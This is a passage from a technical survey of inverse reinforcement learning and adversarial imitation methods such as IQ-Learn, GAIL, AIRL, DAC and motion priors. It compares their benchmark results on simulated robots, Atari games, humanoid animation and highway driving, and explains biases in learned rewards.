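IQ-Learn also works from images. With 20 demonstrations of each Atari game, it scored 19 on Pong, where the expert scored 21, and 320 on Breakout, where the expert scored 376. On BeamRider it reached only about 70% of the expert's score. IQ-Learn needed about 300,000 steps to converge, whereas GAIL and ValueDICE were still close to random play after a million.

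### Reading a reward off Q

After training, the designer can compute a reward for any transition as Q(s, a) − γV(s′). The correlation between the sum of these rewards over an episode and the true return was 0.99 on the hopper, a one-legged robot, 0.86 on the half-cheetah, and 0.67 on Pong. This is a weak test of whether the reward is right, since GAIL's reward also reached 0.90 on the hopper. A high correlation only requires good episodes to score higher than bad ones in the training environment.

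The two-room building shows what goes wrong elsewhere. The expert wants to reach room X and does so with probability 0.71. With a very weak squared penalty, IQ-Learn fits this behaviour with the smallest rewards that explain it. These are 0.14 each for the left door and room X, and −0.34 each for the right door and room Y. The true reward depends only on the room, but splitting the preference between doors and rooms makes the squared penalty smaller.

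After the builder swaps the doors, the result depends on how the designer computes the reward.

| Reward for the new policy | Reaches X, original doors | Reaches X, swapped doors |
|---|---|---|
| Q(s, a) − γV(s′), with the new next state | 0.71 | 0.29 |
| r(s, a), fixed in the original building | 0.71 | 0.49 |
| True reward | 0.71 | 0.71 |

If the designer uses the new next state, the reward formula subtracts γV(s′) and the new Bellman equation adds it back. The old Q-function therefore solves the new problem, and the agent repeats the old policy. Computing the reward in the original building and keeping it fixed avoids this, but the reward for the left door then still includes part of the preference for X.

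Garg and colleagues acknowledge that the dependence on the dynamics prevents straightforward reward transfer. They derive a version that uses only the expert's states and aims to recover a reward that depends only on the state. On the hopper, it scored 2,507 with one demonstration and 3,465 with ten, which is close to the expert's score. They tested imitation on the simulated robots but did not retrain a policy on this reward under changed dynamics.

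In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without Reinforcement Learning*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2023) object that a Q-function method uses data to learn the dynamics, only to remove them later. It is also unclear how such a method could combine demonstrations from several environments, since the same reward would have a different Q-function in each.

Text generation avoids one of these difficulties, a change in dynamics like the swapped doors, because adding a token (a word or part of a word) works the same way for every prompt. The state is the text so far, the action is the next token, and the next state is the text with that token added. Behavioural cloning is then the usual training of a language model to predict the next token, and the offline IQ-Learn objective adds a penalty on the reward that the model's Q-values imply for each token. Wulfmeier and colleagues applied inverse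 reinforcement learning to language models in 2024. The model can still produce passages unlike anything in the training text, where no demonstrations support its implied rewards.

### Enforcing the Bellman equation

Kang and colleagues want to learn, from recorded data alone, a reward accurate enough to predict behaviour after a change. They keep the likelihood of the expert's actions and replace IQ-Learn's penalty with the squared Bellman error. Calculating this error requires a reward, so they assume the researcher knows the reward of one action in every state, as in Lee and colleagues' study of readers.

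Random outcomes can inflate the loss. If an action leads to a state worth +1 or −1 with equal chance, the average next value is 0, but squaring the error from one recorded outcome at a time would add about 1 to the loss even for a perfect Q-function. A second function therefore estimates the part of the error due to chance, and training alternates between this function and the Q-function.

This brings back an alternating procedure, but with a proof that it converges. Kang and colleagues show that their loss satisfies the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition, which requires the slope to be steep wherever the loss is far above its minimum. Gradient descent therefore cannot settle in a bad local minimum. Under their assumptions, the statistical error shrinks in proportion to the inverse square root of the number of samples, and the reward may be nonlinear.

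The method matched or beat the existing methods in simulations of a classic economics problem, in which a manager decides when to replace bus engines, and of a version with a much larger state space. These tests are closer to economic data than to robot control, where the true reward of an action is seldom known in advance.

### Following the gradient to a reward

Other methods keep the reward as a separate network and improve it directly. Ni and colleagues' f-IRL follows the gradient of a divergence between the expert's state visits and the learner's. That gradient, given earlier, contains a covariance because states share trajectories. Raising the reward of one state makes the trajectories through it more likely, which also increases visits to the other states along those trajectories. The effect of one state's reward on visits to another is therefore proportional to the covariance between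 the two states' visit counts.

When f-IRL learns from recorded states, it uses a discriminator only to compare the states the expert and learner visit. Early in training, the learner's trajectories may be so far from the expert's that the exact gradient gives little guidance. Ni and colleagues therefore calculate the gradient over an equal mixture of expert and learner trajectories, which biases it until the learner's trajectories match the expert's.

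The derivation also weights each trajectory by the probability of its transitions times its exponentiated reward. This is the 2008 formula from Ziebart and colleagues, which in the gamble example treats a lucky outcome as if the agent had chosen it. The gradient is therefore exact for the soft-optimal policy only if transitions are deterministic.

Zeng and colleagues return to maximum likelihood, looking for the reward whose soft-optimal policy gives the expert's actions the highest probability. As before, the gradient is the expert's average discounted sum of ∇r_θ minus that of the soft-optimal policy for the current reward. Before each reward update, they take one step towards that policy rather than solving for it. They then update the reward using one expert trajectory and one learner trajectory. If the reward depends only on the state, they do not need the expert's actions.

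The reward steps have to be small so that the policy doesn't fall behind the reward. In the proof, each policy step multiplies the existing error in the Q-values by at most γ, and each reward step adds a new error proportional to its size. If a reward step changes the optimal Q-values by at most d, the error eventually stays below 2d/(1 − γ), or 200d when γ is 0.99.

With suitable step sizes, the average squared gradient after K rounds is of order 1/√K, so halving this bound takes four times as many rounds. Zeng and colleagues describe this as the first such guarantee for nonlinear rewards. A small gradient means only that training has nearly stopped improving the reward, possibly at a poor solution. For linear rewards the likelihood is concave, so training approaches the best possible fit. The proof also assumes a smooth reward and an environment where the starting state's effect on later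 states gradually disappears.

### One demonstration

IQ-Learn and maximum-likelihood learning have both been tested on five simulated robots with a single demonstration. The table gives scores as percentages of the expert's. All columns except the second come from Zeng and colleagues, who averaged over six runs.

| Robot | IQ-Learn, as Garg and colleagues report | IQ-Learn, rerun | GAIL | f-IRL | Maximum likelihood, state-only | Maximum likelihood, state-action |
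|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 100 | 83 | 78 | 86 | 86 | 87 |
| Half-cheetah | 100 | 82 | 65 | 86 | 88 | 80 |
| Walker | 97 | 74 | 21 | 84 | 82 | 84 |
| Ant | 93 | – | 19 | 77 | 79 | 84 |
| Humanoid | 98 | – | 56 | 98 | 101 | 98 |

Zeng and colleagues found IQ-Learn unstable and could not match its published scores for the ant and the humanoid, so they copied those scores into their own comparison. IQ-Learn's copied ant score of 4,363 is lower than their method's 4,984, but the two methods learned from different experts. IQ-Learn reached 93% of the 4,700 scored by Garg and colleagues' expert, while Zeng and colleagues' method reached 84% of the 5,926 scored by theirs.

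The baselines vary just as much. In Garg and colleagues' tests, GAIL reached 76% of the expert's score on the walker and 4% on the humanoid, while here it reached 21% and 56%. Each group was testing its own method against competitors, and these differences between implementations are far larger than the gap between f-IRL and maximum likelihood.

Ni and colleagues found something similar for the older maximum-entropy method in their own experiments, with three runs per method. With one demonstration of the ant, f-IRL based on the forward Kullback–Leibler divergence reached 82% of the expert's score and maximum entropy reached 54%. With 16 demonstrations, they reached 84% and 81%. A new policy trained from scratch on the maximum-entropy reward learned from one demonstration reached 79%, so the reward was evidently better than the policy trained alongside it.

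Retraining on the ant with two disabled legs is a harder test of the reward.

| Source of the reward | Ni and colleagues | Zeng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| IQ-Learn | – | −1.0 |
| AIRL | 130.3 | 130.3 |
| Maximum entropy | 145.5 | – |
| f-IRL | 141.1 | 156.5 |
| Maximum likelihood, state-only | – | 187.7 |
| True reward | 315.5 | 320.2 |

The AIRL score is identical to the one Fu and colleagues published, so both groups probably copied it. IQ-Learn's failure fits the two-room example. Maximum likelihood reached 59% of the score possible with the true reward. This is a substantial result, since GAIL's copied policy scored −29.9 in Ni and colleagues' version of the test. Maximum entropy did slightly better than f-IRL, which suggests that a separate, state-only reward mattered more here than the choice of divergence.

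### Starting from the expert's states

These reward-learning methods still use reinforcement learning to improve the policy, which can take a very large number of interactions with the environment. Suppose a maze has 50 junctions in a row, each with two exits, and only one path leads to the reward. There are about 10¹⁵ paths, and a learner that always starts at the entrance may have to try a large share of them. Swamy and colleagues prove that the number of interactions standard inverse reinforcement learning needs can grow exponentially with the length of the task, even though the demonstrations already show the good path.

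Their remedy is to start practice runs from states in the demonstrations. One of their algorithms first learns what to do on the last step, starting from states the expert reached just before the end. It then learns the step before that, using the policy it already has for the rest of the run, and continues back to the beginning. At each step it picks the policy that best matches the expert under the least favourable reward. For a fixed accuracy on each step, the bound on interactions grows with the fourth power of the task's length, so doubling the length multiplies the bound by 16. By comparison, doubling the number of junctions in the maze squares the number of paths.

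The drawback of this saving is that the learner's shortfall can grow with the square of the task's length, as it can for behavioural cloning. This is because the learner practises from the expert's states, but in use it has to continue from wherever its own mistakes have taken it.

Practice runs still give it an advantage over cloning in some cases. In one example, the agent moves along three rows and has to stay in the top two, while the expert always takes the middle row. Suppose the learner's policy for the second step sometimes slips down a row and its later policies go straight on. A cloned first step follows the expert along the middle, so a slip leaves the agent in the bottom row for the rest of the task. A learner that practices the whole run discovers that it should move up first, so that a slip only takes it back to the middle row.

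For practical use, Swamy and colleagues propose FILTER, which mixes starts from expert states with ordinary starts, which expose the learner to the consequences of its own mistakes. They report that FILTER was more efficient than standard inverse reinforcement learning on continuous control tasks.

Restarting is easy in a simulator, but *The Virtues of Pessimism in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that it may be impractical to put a real robot into a particular state. It proposes pessimistic Q-values, which discourage the learner from leaving the states the expert visits. With only a low reward outside those states, an ordinary learner would still have to try each path to find out that it is bad. Errors can still compound with pessimism, and in the worst case a difference of ε in the actions becomes a difference of ε/(1 − γ) in the visits.

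Expert data can also speed up learning without restarts. *Accelerating Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Expert Bootstrapping* (2024) adds the expert's transitions to the learner's stored experience, so the learner can discover valuable states before it can reach them. It also uses the expert's next action when estimating the value of an expert state, because the learner's next action may still be poor. Both changes work with any method whose policy learner reuses stored experience, including f-IRL and maximum entropy. They significantly shortened the time needed to reach expert performance on standard simulated robots, but the changes do not yet have a strong theoretical justification.

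## Results on high-dimensional continuous control

Ho and Ermon introduced GAIL in 2016 and tested it on nine simulated tasks. Three were small classic problems, such as balancing a pole on a cart. The other six used robots, from an arm with two controls to a humanoid with 17 controls and 376 observed quantities. For each task, they trained an expert with TRPO on the true reward, then hid that reward from the learners.

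The benchmark uses only about 50 state-action pairs from each demonstration. In *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) explain that this means keeping every twentieth step, which is done to make imitation harder. They say that behavioural cloning is competitive with GAIL when the demonstrations are complete. The benchmark therefore tests the methods under conditions that are unusually hard for behavioural cloning.

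The other two baselines were neural-network versions of feature matching with linear rewards, one using Abbeel and Ng's set of rewards and the other Syed and Schapire's. Both were trained with as much environment interaction as GAIL. The table scales scores so that a random policy gets 0 and the expert gets 100. Each cell gives the score with the fewest demonstrations, then the score with the most.

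| Robot | Demonstrations | Cloning | Linear, Abbeel and Ng | Linear, Syed and Schapire | GAIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-cheetah | 4 / 25 | −4 / 84 | 21 / 17 | 27 / 24 | 101 / 108 |
| Hopper | 4 / 25 | 1 / 95 | 100 / 93 | 86 / 97 | 101 / 100 |
| Walker | 4 / 25 | 0 / 24 | 54 / 65 | 74 / 70 | 73 / 102 |
| Ant | 4 / 25 | 39 / 77 | −46 / −118 | −132 / −74 | 76 / 98 |
| Humanoid | 80 / 240 | 13 / 59 | 53 / 54 | 53 / 53 | 107 / 108 |

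GAIL reached at least 70% of the expert's performance on all five robots with every dataset. Behavioral cloning never reached 60% on the humanoid, and the linear methods did worse than random actions on the ant. More demonstrations didn't help the linear methods much, which suggests that they were limited by the rewards they could represent.

GAIL clearly failed only on the remaining robot, the reaching arm. With four demonstrations it scored −67, compared with −43 for random actions, −11 for cloning and −4 for the expert. A small entropy bonus raised GAIL's score to −32, still well behind cloning. The classic problems were simple and left little room for improvement. Ho and Ermon describe GAIL as always better than its rivals on them, but linear feature matching scored slightly higher in several of their own results.

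Each score for the five robots in the table is an average over 50 trajectories, apparently from a single trained policy, so the table does not show how much retraining would change the score. Cloning's scores on the walker suggest that it could change a lot. They were 0 with 4 demonstrations, 89 with 11, 19 with 18 and 24 with 25.

GAIL's demonstration datasets were small, but its learner had to collect 25 million state-action pairs of its own for most of the robots and 75 million for the humanoid.

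### Imitating with a reward inside

In 2017, Fu and colleagues tested whether learning a reward makes AIRL worse at imitation. They gave each method 50 demonstrations and averaged the scores over five runs.

| Method | Pendulum | Ant | Swimmer | Half-cheetah |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trajectory discriminator | −261.5 | 460.6 | −10.6 | −670.7 |
| GAIL | −226.0 | 1358.7 | 140.2 | 1642.8 |
| AIRL, state-action reward | −204.7 | 1238.6 | 139.1 | 1839.8 |
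| AIRL, state-only reward | −221.5 | 1089.3 | 136.4 | 891.9 |
| Expert | −179.6 | 1537.9 | 141.1 | 1811.2 |

AIRL and GAIL performed about equally well, each ahead on two tasks. This is evidence against Ho and Ermon's view that learning a reward is indirect and takes a lot of computation, at least when the learner trains the reward and the policy together. The trajectory discriminator did reasonably well only on the pendulum. On the swimmer it scored −10.6, hardly better than the −11.5 for random actions.

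The two sets of experiments are not directly comparable. Ho and Ermon's ant expert scored 4,228 and Fu and colleagues' scored 1,538, so a raw ant score means little without the expert's score. Fu and colleagues also point out that these tasks involve no transfer, and compare them to testing on the training set. Their scores measure the policy that AIRL trained alongside its reward, not whether a new policy could learn from the finished reward.

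### A reward for staying alive

An episode often ends when the simulated robot falls over, and standard implementations give no reward after that. The sign of the learned reward can then matter more than which actions it scores highest.

Suppose the discriminator has learned nothing and outputs D = 0.5 for every state-action pair. With γ = 0.99, the three common reward formulas give the following returns.

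| Reward | Per step | Falls after 50 steps | Never falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| −log(1 − D), used by GAIL | 0.69 | 27.4 | 69.3 |
| log D | −0.69 | −27.4 | −69.3 |
| log D − log(1 − D), used by AIRL | 0 | 0 | 0 |

GAIL's reward, −log(1 − D), is always positive because 1 − D is less than 1. Each extra step therefore adds to the return, and the robot learns to stay upright. With log D as the reward, which is always negative, each extra step lowers the return, so the robot does best to fall immediately and end the episode.

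Kostrikov and colleagues tested the first case on the hopper by fixing the discriminator at 0.5 and using no demonstrations. They still got a score of about 1,000, roughly a third of the expert's and better than cloning. A fair baseline for GAIL on the hopper is therefore about 1,000, rather than the 14 that random actions score. GAIL scores around 3,600, well above this baseline, so the bonus explains only part of its success. The half-cheetah is a cleaner test because its episodes all have the same length.

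The same bonus does harm when the expert finishes quickly. In an example from Kostrikov and colleagues, the expert goes from state 1 to state 2 and then to the goal. The learner goes from 1 to 2, back to 1, to 2 again and then to the goal. The move from 1 to 2 makes up half of the expert's moves and half of the learner's, so the best discriminator gives it D = 0.5. The move to the goal makes up half of the expert's moves but a quarter of the learner's, so it gets D = 2/3. The step back gets D = 0.

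In natural logarithms, GAIL's rewards for these moves are 0.69, 1.10 and 0. With γ = 0.99, the direct route has a return of 0.69 + 0.99 × 1.10 = 1.78. The detour collects the reward for moving from 1 to 2 twice, for a return of 2.44. The learner therefore gets no incentive to drop the detour, although the discriminator correctly classifies the step back as a move the expert never makes. The direct route has the higher return only if γ is below about 0.73.

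AIRL's reward can be positive or negative, but it can still encourage the learner to end episodes early. Early in training, the discriminator easily distinguishes the learner's clumsy behaviour from the expert's. If it assigns D = 0.1 to the learner's state-action pairs, the reward is −2.2 per step, and the learner can improve its return by ending the episode sooner instead of imitating the expert.

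Kostrikov and colleagues solve this by letting the episode continue in an absorbing state, which the agent can never leave. An extra input to the discriminator indicates whether the agent is in this state, and the discriminator learns a reward for it as it does for any other state. This reward is low after a fall if the expert rarely falls, and high if the expert finishes quickly.

This makes the practice consistent again with the theory of occupancy matching, in which the taxi driver's time at home after leaving the rank also counted. Ending the count at the last step omits such visits. In the detour example, if the discriminator compares discounted visits including those to the goal, the expert's direct route has a return of 70.0, higher than the detour's 69.0.

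The absorbing-state correction mattered in a test with a simulated robot arm. People wearing virtual-reality headsets demonstrated how to reach a block, or push one block next to another, as fast as possible. With GAIL's reward and no absorbing state, the learner failed completely despite 600 demonstrations, but it learned quickly once the absorbing state was added.

### Fewer steps of practice

GAIL discards its experience after each policy update because TRPO needs data from the current policy. Kostrikov and colleagues' full method, Discriminator-Actor-Critic (DAC), stores every transition and trains both the policy and the discriminator on samples from this store. It trains the policy with TD3, a reinforcement learning algorithm that can learn from old data, and recalculates the reward for each sampled transition with the latest discriminator.

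Strictly speaking, this changes what the learner matches, because the discriminator now compares the expert with a mixture of all the policies the learner has used. Suppose a learner takes the commuter's three routes with the right frequencies of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, but half of its stored mornings come from an earlier policy that used the routes equally. AIRL's reward formula then gives 0.25, −0.05 and −0.77, which pushes the learner towards the free route even though its frequencies are already correct. Importance weights would remove the bias, but Kostrikov and colleagues left them out and found that the method still worked well.

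DAC adds a gradient penalty to keep the discriminator from memorising the demonstrations. The penalty discourages the discriminator's output from changing too sharply between similar inputs.

With four demonstrations and ten runs per task, DAC needed about a tenth as many environment steps as GAIL on average. It outperformed GAIL on every simulated robot tested when both were trained for a million steps. In one comparison, replacing TRPO with PPO had reduced the number of steps GAIL needed only from about 25 million to 10 million. Even a million steps is a lot for a physical robot, but practical in simulation.

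### Half a million trained agents

DAC and most of its competitors each changed several things at once. Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues (2021), in *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?*, tried to separate the effects by training over 500,000 agents with randomly chosen settings for more than 50 design choices. The ten tasks included the five robots in the first table and three tasks for a simulated five-fingered hand. The agents had 11 demonstrations per task and again saw only every twentieth step.

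Orsini and colleagues' results support the explanation of GAIL's survival bonus. Without an absorbing state, GAIL's reward did much better than the alternatives on tasks where episodes can end early. Adding an absorbing state removed this advantage. They conclude that, without one, the bias in the reward drives much of the learning on these tasks.

Reusing old experience was also important. PPO needed far more interaction with the environment than the three algorithms that learn from stored data, which performed about equally well. In most environments, keeping all past data in the replay buffer worked best. This included the data used to train the discriminator, despite the bias shown in the commuter example.

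Regularising the discriminator helped less than earlier work had suggested. Well-tuned learners performed excellently on the half-cheetah, hopper, walker and ant without any explicit regularisation. Regularisation did help on the humanoid and the hand tasks. The best choice overall was spectral normalisation, which limits how much each layer can amplify a change in its input. Dropout and weight decay, which are standard in supervised learning, did about as well as the gradient penalty. A very low learning rate for the discriminator could partly replace regularisation.

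Some routine details mattered more than the choice of algorithm. Rescaling the observations to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 could greatly improve or damage performance, depending on the environment. By contrast, starting from a cloned policy, which Ho and Ermon had suggested to save time, helped little. The cloned policy usually got worse immediately because the untrained discriminator and value network provided poor training signals.

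Orsini and colleagues found that building the policy's log-probability into the discriminator, as AIRL does, clearly hurt performance, mainly because it worked badly with SAC. Ni, Zeng and their colleagues also had difficulties with this combination. AIRL's separate potential function made little difference, but it is meant to help the reward transfer, which Orsini and colleagues did not test.

Like most researchers in this area, Orsini and colleagues judged the settings by the true reward. They report the 95th percentile of the resulting scores, which is roughly what a researcher could expect from trying 13 random configurations and keeping the best. Someone who needs imitation because no reward is available can't choose the best configuration this way.

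### When the expert is a person

Nearly all of these demonstrations came from other reinforcement learning agents. Orsini and colleagues also used recordings of people controlling the simulated hand to open a door and hammer a nail, and the best settings were different for those recordings.

| Choice | Demonstrations from trained agents | Demonstrations from people |
|---|---|---|
| Best reward formula | log D − log(1 − D) | −log(1 − D) |
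| Showing the discriminator the actions | usually helps | hurts |
| Regularising the discriminator | helps on harder tasks | helps more |
| Size of the discriminator | less important | smaller is better |

People behave differently from trained agents. They may pause to think before acting, so in the same recorded state the most common action is to do nothing and the useful action is rare. They also decided when the task was complete, whereas the learner always had to continue for exactly 200 steps. It may therefore be impossible for the learner to match their state visits exactly.

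Orsini and colleagues suggest that this explains the change in the best reward. With an ideal discriminator, AIRL's formula corresponds to the reverse Kullback–Leibler divergence, which can be infinite, while GAIL's corresponds to the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is bounded. When some mismatch is unavoidable, a bounded divergence penalizes it less severely.

The explanation is plausible but rests on two tasks, and some of the hammering demonstrations appear to have been failures. The warning about benchmarks, that a method tuned on artificial experts may perform poorly with human ones, is stronger than the advice about formulas.

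### Motion priors: style from people, purpose from a reward

Animators often have recordings of the movements they want but no recording of the exact task. Peng, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *AMP*, therefore use adversarial imitation for only half of the problem. Their adversarial motion prior is a discriminator that compares a simulated character's movements with a collection of motion clips. Its output becomes a style reward, r_style(s, s′), to which the designer adds a task reward for the goal:

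r = w_task r_task + w_style r_style.

The discriminator receives pairs of successive states, as in imitation from observation, because motion clips contain no actions. For an obstacle course, the task reward can measure forward progress, while the clips show running, jumping and rolling. The character learns when to use each movement without anyone labelling the clips or planning their order.

Earlier animation methods rewarded the character for staying close to a particular recorded pose at each moment, so they needed a way to choose which clip to follow. Peng and colleagues report that their characters move about as well as those from the best of these methods. Previous adversarial imitation methods had produced much worse movement.

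This deliberately departs from matching the expert's occupancy measure. A character that matched it exactly would run, jump and roll as often as in the clips, regardless of the obstacles ahead. The task reward changes these proportions, while the style reward keeps each movement similar to those in the clips.

Engineers have since adopted the method widely for humanoid robots. *PhysHSI* (2025) uses it for robots that interact with objects, and adds a penalty for excessive joint forces and speeds. *Learning to Walk in Costume* (2025) trains robots that wear decorative shells, so it adds rewards for protecting the shells from impacts. *DAMP* (2026) applies motion priors to walking and adjusts the balance between task and style during training.

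A single discriminator may not suit every situation, since a movement that looks right for getting up looks wrong for walking. *Towards Adaptive Humanoid Control via Multi-Behavior Distillation and Reinforced Fine-Tuning* (2025) uses one discriminator for walking and another for recovering from falls. *Unified Walking, Running, and Recovery for Humanoids via State-Dependent Adversarial Motion Priors* (2026) also uses two, and gives the locomotion discriminator the commanded speed as an input, so that it can favor a gait between a walk and a run at intermediate speeds. *Humanoid Dodgeball* (2026) uses 90 clips of people dodging to train a robot to avoid flying objects, with separate discriminators for dodging left, right, forwards and backwards.

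The sign of the reward matters here too. *Humanoid Dodgeball* calculates the style reward as

max(0, 1 − ¼(d − 1)²),

where d is the discriminator's score and need not be a probability. A score of 1 gets the full reward of 1, a score of 0 gets 0.75, and a score of −1 or below gets nothing. The reward is never negative, so wherever a fall ends the episode it also encourages the robot to stay on its feet. For a humanoid this bias is usually welcome, and the designer can use the task reward to penalise delay. *Learning to Walk in Costume* gives the style reward as log D in its text but as −log D in its list of rewards. Taken literally, the second version would reward the robot for moving unlike a person, so it is probably a slip or a different sign convention.

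A motion prior can only enforce what its discriminator observes. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) argue in *ADP* that poses alone leave out the physics of balance, so their discriminator instead observes quantities such as centre-of-mass motion, momentum and contact forces. Trajectory optimisation replaces the human expert, computing suitable reference movements from a model. In their tests, the robot withstood 16.7% stronger pushes at an 80% success rate than it did with an ordinary motion prior, the strongest baseline, and recovered in 47.9% less time on average.

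In all these systems, the designer still writes the part of the reward that describes the goal. The systems' success is therefore good evidence that adversarial training can work on complicated bodies, but much weaker evidence that it can discover what an expert wants.

### Simulated drivers

Developers of autonomous vehicles need simulated traffic that behaves like real traffic, because testing on roads is slow and dangerous. In *Modeling Human Driving Behavior through Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, Bhattacharyya, Wulfe and colleagues (2020) trained simulated drivers on 45 minutes of recordings from a 640-metre stretch of US Highway 101 in Los Angeles. The policy takes as input the car's position and speed, information about the car in front, and readings from 20 simulated laser beams. It controls acceleration and turning.

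Over short periods, policies trained by behavioral cloning predicted a car's position about as well as GAIL. Over longer periods their errors accumulated, and they left the road far more often. GAIL stayed on the road for extended periods and had fewer collisions. A version of GAIL with a memory of past observations came closest to the human statistics on most measures, although it braked hard less often than people do.

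GAIL collided about as often as a hand-written controller that should never collide. Bhattacharyya and colleagues suspect that the simulator caused some of the collisions, because the other cars mostly replay their recorded paths and can't react to the learner.

A policy trained to control a single car soon fails when it also drives many of the others, because each car's small errors put its neighbours in situations that the recordings do not contain. Bhattacharyya and colleagues therefore trained one shared policy on many cars at once, adding ten cars every 200 rounds and finishing with 100. Its performance declined much more slowly than the single-car policy's as the number of controlled cars increased.

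They also added penalties for collisions, leaving the road and hard braking. The resulting drivers had fewer such incidents, as expected, but their positions and speeds were also closer to those of the real drivers. The penalties appear to have helped the learner avoid situations from which it could learn little about normal driving.

Drivers also differ in style. In a separate test on an oval track, computer-controlled cars drove in one of four styles, such as aggressive or passive. GAIL kept to a car's style for about ten seconds and then drifted towards average driving. Burn-InfoGAIL, a modified version, first infers a car's style from a short stretch of its driving and passes this to the policy. It predicted speed and position best over 30 seconds. The test was easier than sorting real drivers, whose styles do not fall into four distinct groups.

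All of these driving methods aim for a realistic policy. The discriminator's reward helps to train it, and nobody needs the reward afterwards.

### Learning from images

With images, a discriminator can recognise the expert by many features that have nothing to do with the task. If the lighting was brighter in the demonstrations, the discriminator can tell the expert from the learner by brightness alone, and no change in behaviour can improve the learner's reward. The same problem arose in Christiano's video game with the star that the learner could never collect.

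GAIL's results on Atari games, described earlier, were correspondingly weak, although a rival ran the tests. Supplying part of the goal directly can help the learner. Kostrikov and colleagues cite a 2018 project on vision-based robot skills in which Zhu and colleagues combined imitation with an occasional reward for success. As with motion priors, the demonstrations then guide the learner but no longer have to define the task.

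### Policy, reward or transfer

A high score may show only that the policy trained alongside the reward imitates the expert. There is stronger evidence for the learned reward if it can train a new policy in the same environment, or even after the dynamics change.

| Result | What it provides evidence for | Did the designer supply a task reward? |
|---|---|---|
| GAIL on nine simulated tasks | Policy imitated | No |
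| DAC on simulated robots and block tasks | Policy imitated | No |
| Orsini and colleagues' ten tasks | Policy imitated | Only to compare settings |
| GAIL on highway driving | Policy imitated | No, but one version adds penalties |
| Motion priors for characters and humanoids | Style imitated while pursuing a given goal | Yes |
| GAIL on Atari images | Little or no imitation after a million steps | No |
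| AIRL on four simulated tasks | Policy imitated, finished reward not tested | No |
| Guided cost learning on a real robot arm | Reward learned, reliable for plates but not for pouring | No |
| AIRL on the ant with two disabled legs | Reward transferred, with 41% of the score possible under the true reward | No |
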